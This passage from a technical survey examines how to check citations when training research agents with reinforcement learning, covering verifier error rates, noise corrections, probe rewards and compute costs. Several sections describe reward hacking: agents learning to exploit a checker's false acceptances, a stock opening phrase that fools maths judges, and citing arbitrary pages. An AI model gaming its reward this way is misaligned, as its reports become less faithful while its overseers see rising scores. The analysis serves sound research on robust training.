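A fixed threshold or sampling rate does not account for how much evidence a particular claim needs. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide how much evidence to gather for each claim. The model can search the web, open a page or give a verdict, with at most 30 tool calls per claim. They trained it first on 4,361 examples in which GPT-5.1 had reviewed a mid-sized model's steps, then with reinforcement learning on claims it had not reliably judged correctly.

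The reward gives 1 for a correct verdict, 0.05 for valid formatting and up to 0.15 for using few tool calls. Attempts with three calls or fewer get no tool-call bonus, so the model can't earn it by guessing early. For the other attempts, the bonus depends on the fewest calls that any correct one among them used for the same claim. An attempt gets the full 0.15 if it uses at most one call more than that minimum, and the bonus halves for every two calls beyond the minimum. If the minimum is 5, an attempt with 6 calls gets 0.15 and one with 9 gets 0.0375. A wrong verdict can earn at most 0.20, well below the 1 for a correct verdict.

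After reinforcement learning, the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 70.4%, while its calls per claim fell only 9%, from 9.92 to 9.07. The call bonus may not have caused that drop, since a version trained with plain GRPO, without the bonus, used only 8.02 calls, although it was less accurate on all four benchmarks in that comparison. The full method seems to have improved the model's searches more than it reduced their number.

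Nine calls per claim would be too many for a reward, since checking eight reports of 80 claims each would take about 5,800 calls. OpenFC also searches the web for evidence, while a citation checker already has the cited page. The same training could suit a checker that reads two chunks of a stored page and then decides whether to open more. The training would need a bonus based on tokens read, and the checker would have to read a minimum amount before rejecting a claim, because stopping early risks missing the support. Wang and colleagues did not test a version like this.

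### Replacing the judge with probes

The cheapest option in this group, RLFR, calls no judge during training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which gets the reward from probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the internal values it computes while processing text). If a model's activations differ when it states something it is unsure of, a probe can learn to detect the difference.

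Prasad and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and label claims written by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, then trained probes to predict the labels. During reinforcement learning, one probe finds claims in Gemma's answers and another flags the ones likely to be false. Gemma then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and other probes score the retractions and corrections. These scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training can't increase its reward by changing its activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes score too highly, but the researchers saw no sign of this.

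The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Most of that reduction came from running the probes while Gemma answered and inserting corrections into the text, choosing the best of 32 candidates each time. The trained model on its own made only 10% fewer false claims. In use, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56% of the false claims. An earlier version that asked Gemma to grade its own corrections in words, instead of using probes, made the model less accurate.

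Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring 300 training steps cost $3,818 with probes, compared with $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The two sums are:

- Probes: 12.43 hours × 128 GPUs × $2.40 per GPU-hour = $3,818
- Gemini: 32,768 samples × 300 steps × $35 per 1,000 searches = $344,064

The Gemini figure includes only search fees, at one search per sample, so the actual cost would have been higher. The probe figure leaves out the cost of the Gemini labels used to train the probes.

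The ninetyfold gap is misleading for citation checking, because a verifier that already has the page incurs no search fee. The probes cost about 39 cents per 1,000 scored samples. Han and colleagues paid $3.65 per 1,000 claims, about nine times as much, for GPT-5-mini reading full pages in groups of up to ten. MiniCheck would cost about 29 cents per 1,000 claims if it read whole 12,000-token pages at its benchmark speed. The comparison is rough, because a sample in RLFR is one attempted correction or retraction rather than a claim, but it suggests that probes have no clear price advantage over a small checker.

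The probes in RLFR also don't take the cited page as input. They measure the model's confidence in a claim, not whether the page supports it. Suppose two reports contain the same true sentence, but only one cites a page that states it. A probe applied only to the sentence gives both the same score. It may also reject a claim taken correctly from last week's news because the model learned something different in training. An agent rewarded this way could score well by writing what it learned in training and citing any page.

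A developer could give the model the page and train a probe to detect support instead of belief. Reading the page would bring back much of the computation that probes avoid, and Prasad and colleagues did not try it. They suggest a cascade in which a more expensive verifier takes over when a probe's output is uncertain. For citations, that cascade would skip claims that the model confidently recalls but the page doesn't contain. A safer approach is to use the probe's uncertainty to set the sampling probabilities in the correction formula. If belief predicts support poorly, the estimate becomes noisier but stays unbiased, because every claim still has some chance of going to a judge that reads the page.

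## How much checking error training can bear

Small checkers, retrieved passages and cascades all reduce the compute needed for each verdict, but they all get some verdicts wrong. How much this matters depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that the agent can affect. Random errors should matter little, because each reward averages dozens of verdicts and a training run averages thousands of rewards. But reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the reward, so if the errors do follow such a pattern, the agent is likely to learn to write the kinds of claims that the verifier misjudges in its favour.

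### When errors average out

Suppose a verifier accepts a supported claim with probability s and an unsupported one with probability f. If a share p of a report's claims are supported, its average score is

sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

As long as s is greater than f, a more faithful report scores higher on average. The gap between any two reports is multiplied by s − f.

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of supported claims (s = 0.9) and 20% of unsupported ones (f = 0.2). It scores two reports of 40 claims each, one with 38 supported claims (95%) and the other with 34 (85%). Their average scores are 0.865 and 0.795, so the true gap of 0.10 shrinks to 0.07. Each verdict also varies by chance, with a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a supported claim and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for an unsupported one. If the errors are independent, these variances add up to 7.76 over both reports. The better report gets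 2.8 more accepted claims on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so it ranks higher about 84% of the time, counting each tie as half.

The table repeats the calculation for other verifiers and for reports twice as long, with the same 95% and 85% of claims supported.

| s | f | s − f | Better report ranks higher, 40 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 97% | over 99% |
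| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 84% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 70% | 77% |

The last row is close to MiniCheck's benchmark result. Since s − f equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, MiniCheck's 74.7% gives 0.49. Even this verifier ranks the two reports correctly more often than not, and it does so more often when the reports are longer. If the program checks only a sample of the claims, sampling error adds to the noise.

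The shrinkage itself does no harm in GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the original advantages. Only the random noise remains.

### Random errors over a whole run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do over a full GRPO run. They modelled tasks such as programming, where each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. If w is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, it changes over time at the rate

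dw/dt = −η × (s − f)/σ × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Every other factor on the right is positive, so the outcome depends on the sign of s − f. Wrong answers die out if s is greater than f and take over if f is greater. If the two are equal, the model learns nothing. As long as s is greater than f, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. By the paper's estimate, a verifier with s − f = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

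They tested this by adding random errors to the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose when s − f was positive and fell when it was negative.

A real run stops after a fixed number of steps, though, so the speed of learning affects the result. In the same model, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If it ever does, the share falls only in proportion to 1/t. Late in training, ten times as many steps would cut wrong answers by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second.

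*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, also concludes that random errors mostly delay learning. It adds that these errors lower the final result when the training budget is fixed and the algorithm penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. How much they lower it depends strongly on the model.

Random checking errors should affect training less for research reports than for programming answers. One wrong verdict reverses a program's entire reward but barely changes a report's, which is an average over many verdicts. However, the theory assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer with the same probability, whatever form the answer takes.

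### When some supported claims are harder to verify

Checkers probably violate that assumption. MiniCheck tended to reject supported claims that required extra reasoning, and a retriever may return only one of the two passages a claim depends on.

Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of supported claims that restate a single sentence, but only 60% of those that combine evidence from several places. Two reports each have 90% of their claims supported. The supported claims in the first report all restate single sentences, so they add 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to its reward. Those in the second all combine evidence, so they add only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the verifier accepts unsupported claims at the same rate in both reports, the rewards differ by 0.315 even though the reports are equally faithful.

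Most reports would contain both kinds of claim, but a mixture can still reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, the two reports have 38 and 34 supported claims out of 40. With f still at 0.2, if half the supported claims in the better report combine evidence and all those in the worse one restate single sentences, the better report scores 0.746 on average and the worse one 0.838. The better report then ranks higher only 10% of the time. Doubling the length of both reports cuts this to 4%, because averaging over more claims reduces the random noise but not the bias.

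For a single claim, too, the agent gets almost as much reward for giving up synthesis as for correcting an error. Replacing an unsupported claim with a sound one that combines evidence raises the chance of acceptance from 0.2 to 0.6, a gain of 0.40. Replacing that sound claim with a restated sentence raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.95, a gain of 0.35.

Some verifier biases cancel out because GRPO compares reports on the same question. A verifier that is equally harsh on every report about chemistry, for example, lowers all eight scores by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. A bias matters when it affects some reports in a group more than others, and it matters most when the reports are equally faithful, because the mix of claims in each report can then determine which ones score highest.

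These calculations suggest that training would push an agent towards claims that closely match one sentence on a page. This is an inference, and according to *Checking the Checkers*, nobody has yet published training studies of verification for agents. The verbatim copying in *Copying Is Not Grounding* doesn't confirm the inference, since even a perfect checker would have rewarded it.

### Errors that a model can exploit

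In simpler tasks, verifier errors that follow a pattern have damaged training more than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested verifiers that consistently gave the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training slowed, stopped improving or collapsed. An overall error rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so a developer also needs to know which outputs the verifier gets wrong.

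According to *Checking the Checkers*, plateaus and collapses come from false acceptances that the model can exploit. Systematic errors that the model can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. For the same value of s − f, false acceptances also do more harm than false rejections.

A very simple phrase can trigger a judge to accept wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which judges such as GPT-4o accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong maths answers that opened with "Let's solve this problem step by step". A model that tried this opening by chance during training would earn more reward and use it more often.

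A citation checker could have a similar weakness that its test set barely reveals. Suppose it accepts 90% of unsupported claims that give a real figure from the page for the wrong year, but only 5% of other unsupported claims. If wrong-year claims are 2% of unsupported claims before training, the overall false acceptance rate is about 7%. But a wrong-year claim earns an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for a sound claim that combines evidence. If training made wrong-year claims half of all unsupported claims, the false acceptance rate would rise to 47.5% even though the checker hadn't changed. These numbers are invented, but VeriFastScore often made this type of error.

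If a research agent learns to avoid claims that the checker wrongly rejects, its reports become duller but can remain faithful. If it learns to exploit false acceptances, its reports become less faithful while its reward rises, so the problem doesn't show in the training curve.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows s and f, a program can correct for them. Cai and colleagues start from the same straight line as above and offer two corrections for tasks where each answer is either right or wrong.

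The backward correction estimates the true reward from the noisy one:

corrected reward = (noisy reward − f)/(s − f)

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2), the corrected reward is 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 for an accepted answer and −0.2/0.7 = −0.29 for a rejected one. A correct answer then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, which are the rewards a perfect verifier would give. But dividing by s − f also magnifies the noise, by a factor of 1.4 here and of 10 if s − f were 0.1.

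The forward correction requires only s. It multiplies the update for each accepted answer by 1 − s, or 0.1, and the update for each rejected answer by −s, or −0.9. These multipliers average zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely, and the average update points in the same direction as it would with perfect verdicts.

Both corrections assume that the verifier's error rates are the same for every answer and that, given whether an answer is correct, the verifier's errors don't depend on how the model wrote it. A verifier that favours restated sentences violates both. Cai and colleagues show that the bias left after correction depends on how strongly the verifier's errors vary with features of the text that the model controls.

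The backward correction leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards and GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division by the group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they use the values 0.1 and −0.9 directly.

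Skipping normalisation makes the benefit harder to explain. The forward values are the noisy rewards, 1 and 0, minus 0.9. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, so any gain must come from practical details, such as the small number of answers in each group, GRPO's limit on the size of each update, or the missing normalisation.

### Tests of the corrections

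Cai and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems and tested them on six maths benchmarks. During training, they made the verifier randomly reject 20% of correct answers and accept 10% of wrong ones. With either of two corrections for these errors, the models scored close to models trained with error-free rewards.

Training on uncorrected noisy rewards also reduced abilities outside maths. Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 60.7 to 50.0, and its score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9. After training on clean rewards, the scores were 61.1 and 73.9. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* covers only the task being trained, so it does not predict this kind of loss.

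In another test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in every answer format, but it rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. That makes s either 0.95 or 0.55, close to the invented rates for restated and combined claims above. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on the six benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

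If only the sign of s − f mattered, the model should have improved, because s was greater than f in every format. The decline therefore supports the concern about patterned errors, but it doesn't show that the model was exploiting the favoured formats. Accuracy recovered with both corrections, even though they treat all formats alike and so could not have removed the verifier's bias towards some of them. Much of the damage may have come from the way standard GRPO normalised the noisy rewards. The test also used only one small model.

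For reports, a developer could also correct each kind of claim with its own error rates. With f = 0.2, an accepted claim that combines evidence would count as 0.8/0.4 = 2, and an accepted restatement as 0.8/0.75 = 1.07. The two reports with 90% of claims supported would then both average 0.90. GRPO would not cancel this correction, because the correction changes how the claims within a group compare. A hundred human-labelled supported claims of each kind would be enough to detect a gap in acceptance rates as large as 0.95 against 0.60, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.05.

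Cai and colleagues did not test a correction that varies by kind of claim. If such a correction rewards an accepted combination nearly twice as much as an accepted restatement, the agent could gain reward by making simple claims look like combinations. The rates would also need regular updates, because learned verifiers lose accuracy as the model they score changes, according to *Checking the Checkers*.

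### Training runs that changed the verifier

The most direct way to measure how much a better verifier helps is to repeat a training run and change only the verifier. Cai and colleagues did this to compare a rule-based verifier, which extracts the final answer to a maths problem and compares it with the known solution, with a language model acting as judge. The table gives the average accuracy on the six benchmarks, in percent.

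| Model | Before training | Rule | Language-model judge | Rule with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

Training with the rule, which takes less compute, worked better than training with the judge for all four models, and the judge left Llama worse than before training. A separate check of 500 answers suggests that false acceptances were the reason. The rule rejected 52 correct answers, often because of formatting, but accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

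The last column adds a small second verifier, which rechecks a random tenth of the answers that the rule rejects. If this verifier overturns 10 rejections, the program estimates that the rule made about 100 false rejections in total and uses that estimate in the forward correction. This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule alone and took about 8,300 extra checks for the smaller Qwen model. The estimate assumes that the rule's acceptances are all correct. A citation checker can't make that assumption, so it would need to recheck a sample of acceptances too.

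There is a closer comparison for search agents. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer short questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent keeps the documents it retrieves separate from what it remembers, and it declares which of the two its answer relies on. The reward is

R = correct answer + 0.2 × valid format + 0.1 × answer matches declared source

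Each term is 1 or 0, and a simple exact-match program normally checks the last one. Huang and colleagues replaced that program with Claude Opus 4.8, an expensive judge, and repeated the training, but accuracy improved very little. The average across seven question sets rose from 0.4160 to 0.4187, or about 27 more correct answers in 10,000. Results improved on four sets and declined on three.

This comparison is limited evidence about long reports. The check that changed accounts for at most 0.1 of a possible 1.3 in reward, or 8%, and exact match still determined whether the answer was correct. The answers are also names, dates and short phrases that a program can often find word for word in a document. A claim in a research report is a full sentence, usually reworded and sometimes drawn from several passages, so exact match would reject most sound claims.

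The comparison also measured accuracy, not faithfulness. In a separate test, removing the source-matching term raised the share of responses with fabricated evidence from 4.05% to 6.75%, so the term affects faithfulness. But Huang and colleagues don't report the figure that matters most for citation checking, the fabrication rate for the version trained with Claude.

The numbers are also in some doubt, because the results for the Claude version appear again, digit for digit, in another table as the results of the standard system, which uses exact match. One of the labels may be wrong. The second table describes four rounds of answering with different random seeds, so the reported spread of under 0.002 may not include the variation between training runs.

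Huang and colleagues also tested how a few consistently misleading examples affect an agent. In 5% of the training examples, all questions the model could answer from memory, they replaced the correct evidence with misleading text. The accuracy of Search-R1, an earlier agent that does not track its sources, fell from 0.415 to 0.376, and its rate of fabricated evidence rose from 16.1% to 18.2%. SOAR's accuracy fell less, from 0.448 to 0.429, and its fabrication rate rose only from 4.05% to 4.38%. The errors were in the evidence, not the verdicts, but they consistently rewarded ignoring the sources, and Search-R1 became more likely to do so.

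## What checking costs over a training run

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an open research agent with 8 billion parameters. Each training step used 32 questions with eight rollouts each, or 256 reports. At 80 claims per report, a verifier would have to check 256 × 80 × 500 = 10.24 million claims over 500 such steps.

The table multiplies that number by the 2025 prices Han and colleagues measured with GPT-5-mini, a model from that year. The last column estimates the cost with Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest judge in the earlier price table.

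| What the judge reads | Per 1,000 claims, GPT-5-mini | Whole run, GPT-5-mini | Whole run, Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page, one claim per call | $12.84 | $131,000 | $33,000–$53,000 |
| Full page, up to 20 claims per call | $3.46 | $35,000 | $8,900–$14,000 |
| Retrieved chunks, up to 20 claims per call | $0.95 | $9,700 | $2,400–$3,900 |

Haiku's list price is 2.5 times lower than GPT-5-mini's for input and 4 times lower for output. If it used as many tokens, its bill would be 2.5 to 4 times lower, depending on the mix of input and output. This estimate assumes prompts under 100,000 tokens, and Haiku's accuracy would need a separate test.

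Reading the example report's 240,000 page tokens once costs 6 cents with GPT-5-mini, but checking its 80 claims in groups of up to 20 costs 28 cents at the measured price. Longer pages, fewer claims per page and reasoning before each verdict could all contribute to the gap. A developer can get a better estimate by checking a few hundred of the agent's own reports and scaling up the bill.

Checking can cost more than everything else in a small training run. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained another agent with 8 billion parameters for about $1,700 in total, using 71,680 reports. At GPT-5-mini prices, checking 80 claims in each of those reports would cost about $19,800 if the claims were checked in groups against full pages, or $5,400 with retrieval. Shao and colleagues' final run had 4,000 steps, so at 80 claims per report it would cost eight times as much to check as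 the 500-step example.

### When waiting costs more than the judge

GRPO can't calculate an advantage until it has the scores of all eight reports on a question. In a synchronous run, the trainer also waits for every question in the batch before it updates the model, so one slow reward delays the whole update. If each report has a 1% chance of a long delay, perhaps from a failed request or an overloaded server, the chance of at least one delay in a batch of 256 reports is 1 − 0.99^256, or 92%.

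The training GPUs sit idle while claims are checked. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, the rate in the RLFR estimate, each extra minute of waiting per step costs $20 per GPU over 500 steps. Five extra minutes per step would cost $1,600 on 16 GPUs and $12,800 on 128, and the larger amount is more than the $9,700 total for checking with retrieval.

A provider's rate limit can easily cause such a delay. At a limit of 1,000 requests a minute, checking 20,480 claims one at a time would take more than 20 minutes per step, while making 20 grouped calls per report would take about five minutes. Shao and colleagues' run averaged 25 minutes per step, and they found that adding compute didn't speed it up, because API rate limits held back the rollouts.

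A small checker avoids rate limits but may need many GPUs at once to finish each step quickly. At 105 seconds per report for whole pages, MiniCheck would need seven and a half hours on one GPU for a step of 256 reports. Finishing in five minutes would require about 90 GPUs of the same type, or about 15 with two retrieved chunks per claim. Even with whole pages, the compute for the whole run would cost only about $3,000.

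In ordinary training, computing rewards takes a small part of each step. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, measured a run in which a 7-billion-parameter judge scored the responses of a 14-billion-parameter model. Writing the responses took 71% of the time, scoring them 7% and updating the model 22%. Citation checking would probably take a larger share than scoring did in that run, because three quarters of those responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens and the judge had no web pages to read.

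### Scoring reports as they finish

With asynchronous reward computation, the program sends each report to the verifier as soon as it is complete, while the model is still writing the others. This can hide much of the verification delay because responses vary widely in length. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the longest responses were 25 to 32 times the median length. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that scores each rollout on completion but still synchronises at the end of every iteration, so all the rollouts in an update come from the same version of the model.

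The last report to finish still has to wait for its score. *StageBreaker* (2026) measured this delay in reinforcement learning for video generation. Even with asynchronous scoring, the GPUs that generated the videos spent 13% of each step waiting for the last score. GPUs reserved for scoring can also sit idle while the model updates. In one comparison, that idle time made asynchronous scoring 22% slower than having the same GPUs do both jobs.

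Some of the checking work can start before a rollout ends. *SeekJudge* (2026), which describes a reward system for agents that operate a computer, overlaps judging with the rollout because most of the training overhead came from waiting for the reward model. A citation checker could clean, chunk and embed each page while the agent is still searching. Only extracting and judging the claims would then have to wait for the finished report.

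Asynchronous training shortens the wait further by letting the model write its next batch before it has learned from the current one. The drawback is that rewards arrive for reports written by an older version of the model. The verdicts are still valid, because the report and its pages haven't changed, but the current model might no longer write such a report. If it has already stopped attaching figures to the wrong year, for example, penalties for that mistake teach it little.

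A common safeguard is to limit the lag. *DORA* (2026) gives the condition as

v(current model) − v(model that wrote the rollout) ≤ K

where v is the version number and K is the largest lag allowed. The update also compares how likely each token is under the current version and under the version that wrote it. Shao and colleagues trained with a lag of one step. With that arrangement, verification doesn't lengthen the run as long as scoring and updating together take less time than writing the next batch.

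Longer lags are more controversial. Gao and colleagues warn that training on older rollouts often reduces accuracy and stability, and *History Rhymes* (2025) objects that fully asynchronous training gives the model too many outdated signals. Both papers promote alternative systems, so a developer should test the lag's effect rather than assume it is large.

### Meta's parallel version of VeriScore

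In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers at Meta reduced the delay by running VeriScore's steps in parallel. The original took an average of 2 minutes per response because it did most of its work in sequence. The new version works as follows:

1. It sends all the sentences of a response to the extraction model together.
2. It starts the Google searches for the claims without waiting for each one to return before starting the next.
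3. It sends all the claims to the verification model together.

A pool of eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B handles both extraction and verification, and the average time fell to under 5 seconds per response.

Parallel calls shorten the wait but don't reduce how much text the models process. The verifier used 32 H100s, 44% of the run's 72 GPUs. The average time also doesn't show how many responses the verifier could check at once. If it checked them one at a time, a batch of 256 would take about 21 minutes at 5 seconds each.

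The trained model's responses were also shorter than research reports, averaging about 40 claims, half as many as the example report, and the verifier read search results instead of full pages. Checking a research agent's report would therefore take more hardware or more time.

For the final evaluation, the researchers used a different verifier, the original VeriScore with its own fine-tuned models. By that measure, the average share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. If the model had learned to exploit errors peculiar to Llama-3.3-70B, this gain would probably have been smaller. But both verifiers use the same method, so the evaluation wouldn't reveal a weakness in that method, such as its reliance on short search results.

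### Reusing pages and verdicts

Training repeats work that an evaluation does once, since the eight rollouts on a question often fetch some of the same pages. Suppose each report cites 20 pages, 10 shared by all eight reports and 10 found in no other report. The group then cites 90 different pages instead of 160, so storing the cleaned text, chunks and embeddings for reuse cuts fetching and preparation by 44%.

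The saving grows when training returns to the same questions. Shao and colleagues' run went through its questions 14.5 times, producing eight reports per question each time, or about 116 in total. A store kept for the whole run can serve all 116, instead of only the eight it would serve if the program cleared it after each step.

Storing the pages and their embeddings takes little space. The 128,000 reports in the 500-step example contain 2.56 million page citations. Even if every citation led to a different page, 12,000 tokens of text per page would take up about 120 GB. Embeddings for 12 chunks per page, with 1,024 four-byte numbers each, would take up about the same amount.

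*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes a reward that uses evidence collected before training begins. The system stores up to 10 web pages per prompt and discards prompts with fewer than three reliable documents. It also judges the whole response at once, which avoids a separate call for every claim. Collecting evidence in advance doesn't transfer directly to citation checking, because a research agent chooses its own pages during the rollout.

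A developer can avoid that problem by restricting the agent to a fixed collection. During training, Zhu and colleagues' agent searches only local copies of Wikipedia and scientific papers, so a program could chunk and embed every page in advance. The agent still performed well when later tested on the live web. But a verifier tested only on this cleaner text might be less accurate on live pages, which have menus and broken tables.

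The program can also store verdicts, but it should reuse one only if the claim, the page text and the verifier are all the same. Matching claims by embedding is risky because embeddings capture numbers poorly.

Besides avoiding repeated checks, reusing verdicts gives two rollouts the same score when they make the same claim from the same page, so random variation in the judge can't favour one of them. But if the stored verdict is a false acceptance, every later report that repeats the claim earns the same undeserved reward. An error that might have been occasional and random becomes consistent, so the agent can learn from it. Rechecking a small random share of stored verdicts would limit this.

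When the claims differ but the page is the same, prefix caching can still reuse the computation for the page.

### What published training runs disclose

Published accounts of trained research agents often name the judge but omit its share of the run's compute. Shao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, through an API. They report 27,000 GPU-hours over 70 days on 16 H100s, but their training details don't include the number of judge calls or their cost. Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, and report about 750 GPU-hours on eight A100s. Their cost summary doesn't separate the judge from the rest of training.

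*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a clearer figure. Its judge, GPT-oss-120B, rates each round of an agent's search and runs on one of five GPUs. Training took 11.7 hours with the judge and 8.8 hours on four GPUs without it. The paper reports this as a 33% increase in time, but compute rose 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5 GPU-hours.

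None of these runs shows what it costs to check claims against full cited pages. Shao and colleagues' citation reward, which Zhu and colleagues adapted, compares each claim with the snippets it cites. The judge decides separately whether the snippets support the claim and whether they are relevant to it, so a report with 80 cited claims would need 160 judge calls.

Those calls affect only a small part of the reward. In Zhu and colleagues' version, citations count for 20% of the total, and the judge's verdicts on claims make up 60% of that, or 12% overall. Half of the total comes from a rubric, a checklist averaging seven criteria per question. The 80-claim report would need seven calls for the rubric and 160 for the claim verdicts. Asking for both verdicts on each claim in one call would halve the 160, and grouping claims would reduce it further.

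Shao and colleagues turned their citation reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving results and its many API calls were slowing training dramatically. They turned it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation performance had dropped, so it was active for about a third of the run. Using the reward for the same share of the 500-step example would cut the cost of grouped checking from $35,000 to about $11,500.

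Zhu and colleagues' tests of two earlier versions of DR Tulu suggest that a drop in citation quality can go unnoticed. Between 1,000 and 1,900 training steps, the model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 68.2. On one of them, citation precision fell from 90.6 to 88.6 and citation recall from 76.1 to 73.7. Other changes during training may have contributed to the drop, but a developer who pauses citation checking should still measure citation quality separately on a small sample of reports.

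### Better verdicts or more rollouts

Money saved on verdicts can pay for more rollouts. Shao and colleagues produced about 1.02 million reports with 27,000 GPU-hours, which comes to about 6 cents per report at $2.40 per GPU-hour. Checking 80 claims per report with GPT-5-mini adds 28 cents with grouped full pages and 8 cents with retrieval. The same budget would buy about 2.4 times as many reports with retrieval as with grouped full pages. At the Haiku prices, it would buy 1.6 to 1.9 times as many.

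In exchange, full pages make the verdicts more accurate. In Han and colleagues' tests, they raised the F1 score from 87.3 to 91.6. Whether this gain is worthwhile depends on the kind of errors full pages remove. Extra rollouts average out random errors but not consistent ones, such as those that occur when retrieval regularly misses one of the two passages needed to check a comparison.

Zhu and colleagues' work suggests that a better reward can help more than extra rollouts. They build a tree of sub-questions with documents that answer them, then use it to write both the training question and the rubric. Their agent averaged 68.3 on the three benchmarks after 71,680 rollouts, while the 1,900-step version of DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after 486,400. The two projects also used different questions, search tools and GPUs, so the difference can't be attributed to the rubrics alone.

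A second experiment kept the questions and the number of steps fixed and changed only the rubrics. After 75 steps, the agent averaged 67.1 with rubrics from the tree, 64.8 with rubrics written from the question alone, and 63.3 with rubrics written from the question and search results. The tree rubrics thus gained 2.3 to 3.8 points without extra rollouts, while continuing the main run from 75 to 140 steps, with 87% more rollouts, raised the average by only 1.2 points.

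Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics directly by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. The judge scored the original above the altered version 93.9% of the time with the tree-based rubrics and 86.8% with the search-based ones. The judge and the scoring method were the same, so the gain came from better criteria. These rubrics test whether a report contains the right information, but they don't test whether each cited page supports its claim.

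A better reward can also take less time to compute. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its judgements with a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, in otherwise matched training runs. The probe was trained on labels from GPT-4o that cost about $2.43. The model trained with the probe scored 0.643 on a set of science questions, against 0.594 with the larger judge, and the probe used 2.33 hours of judging time instead of 24.98. Total training time differed less because much of the judging ran in parallel. GPT-4o also graded the final answers, which may have favoured the model trained with the probe, since the probe imitated GPT-4o's labels.
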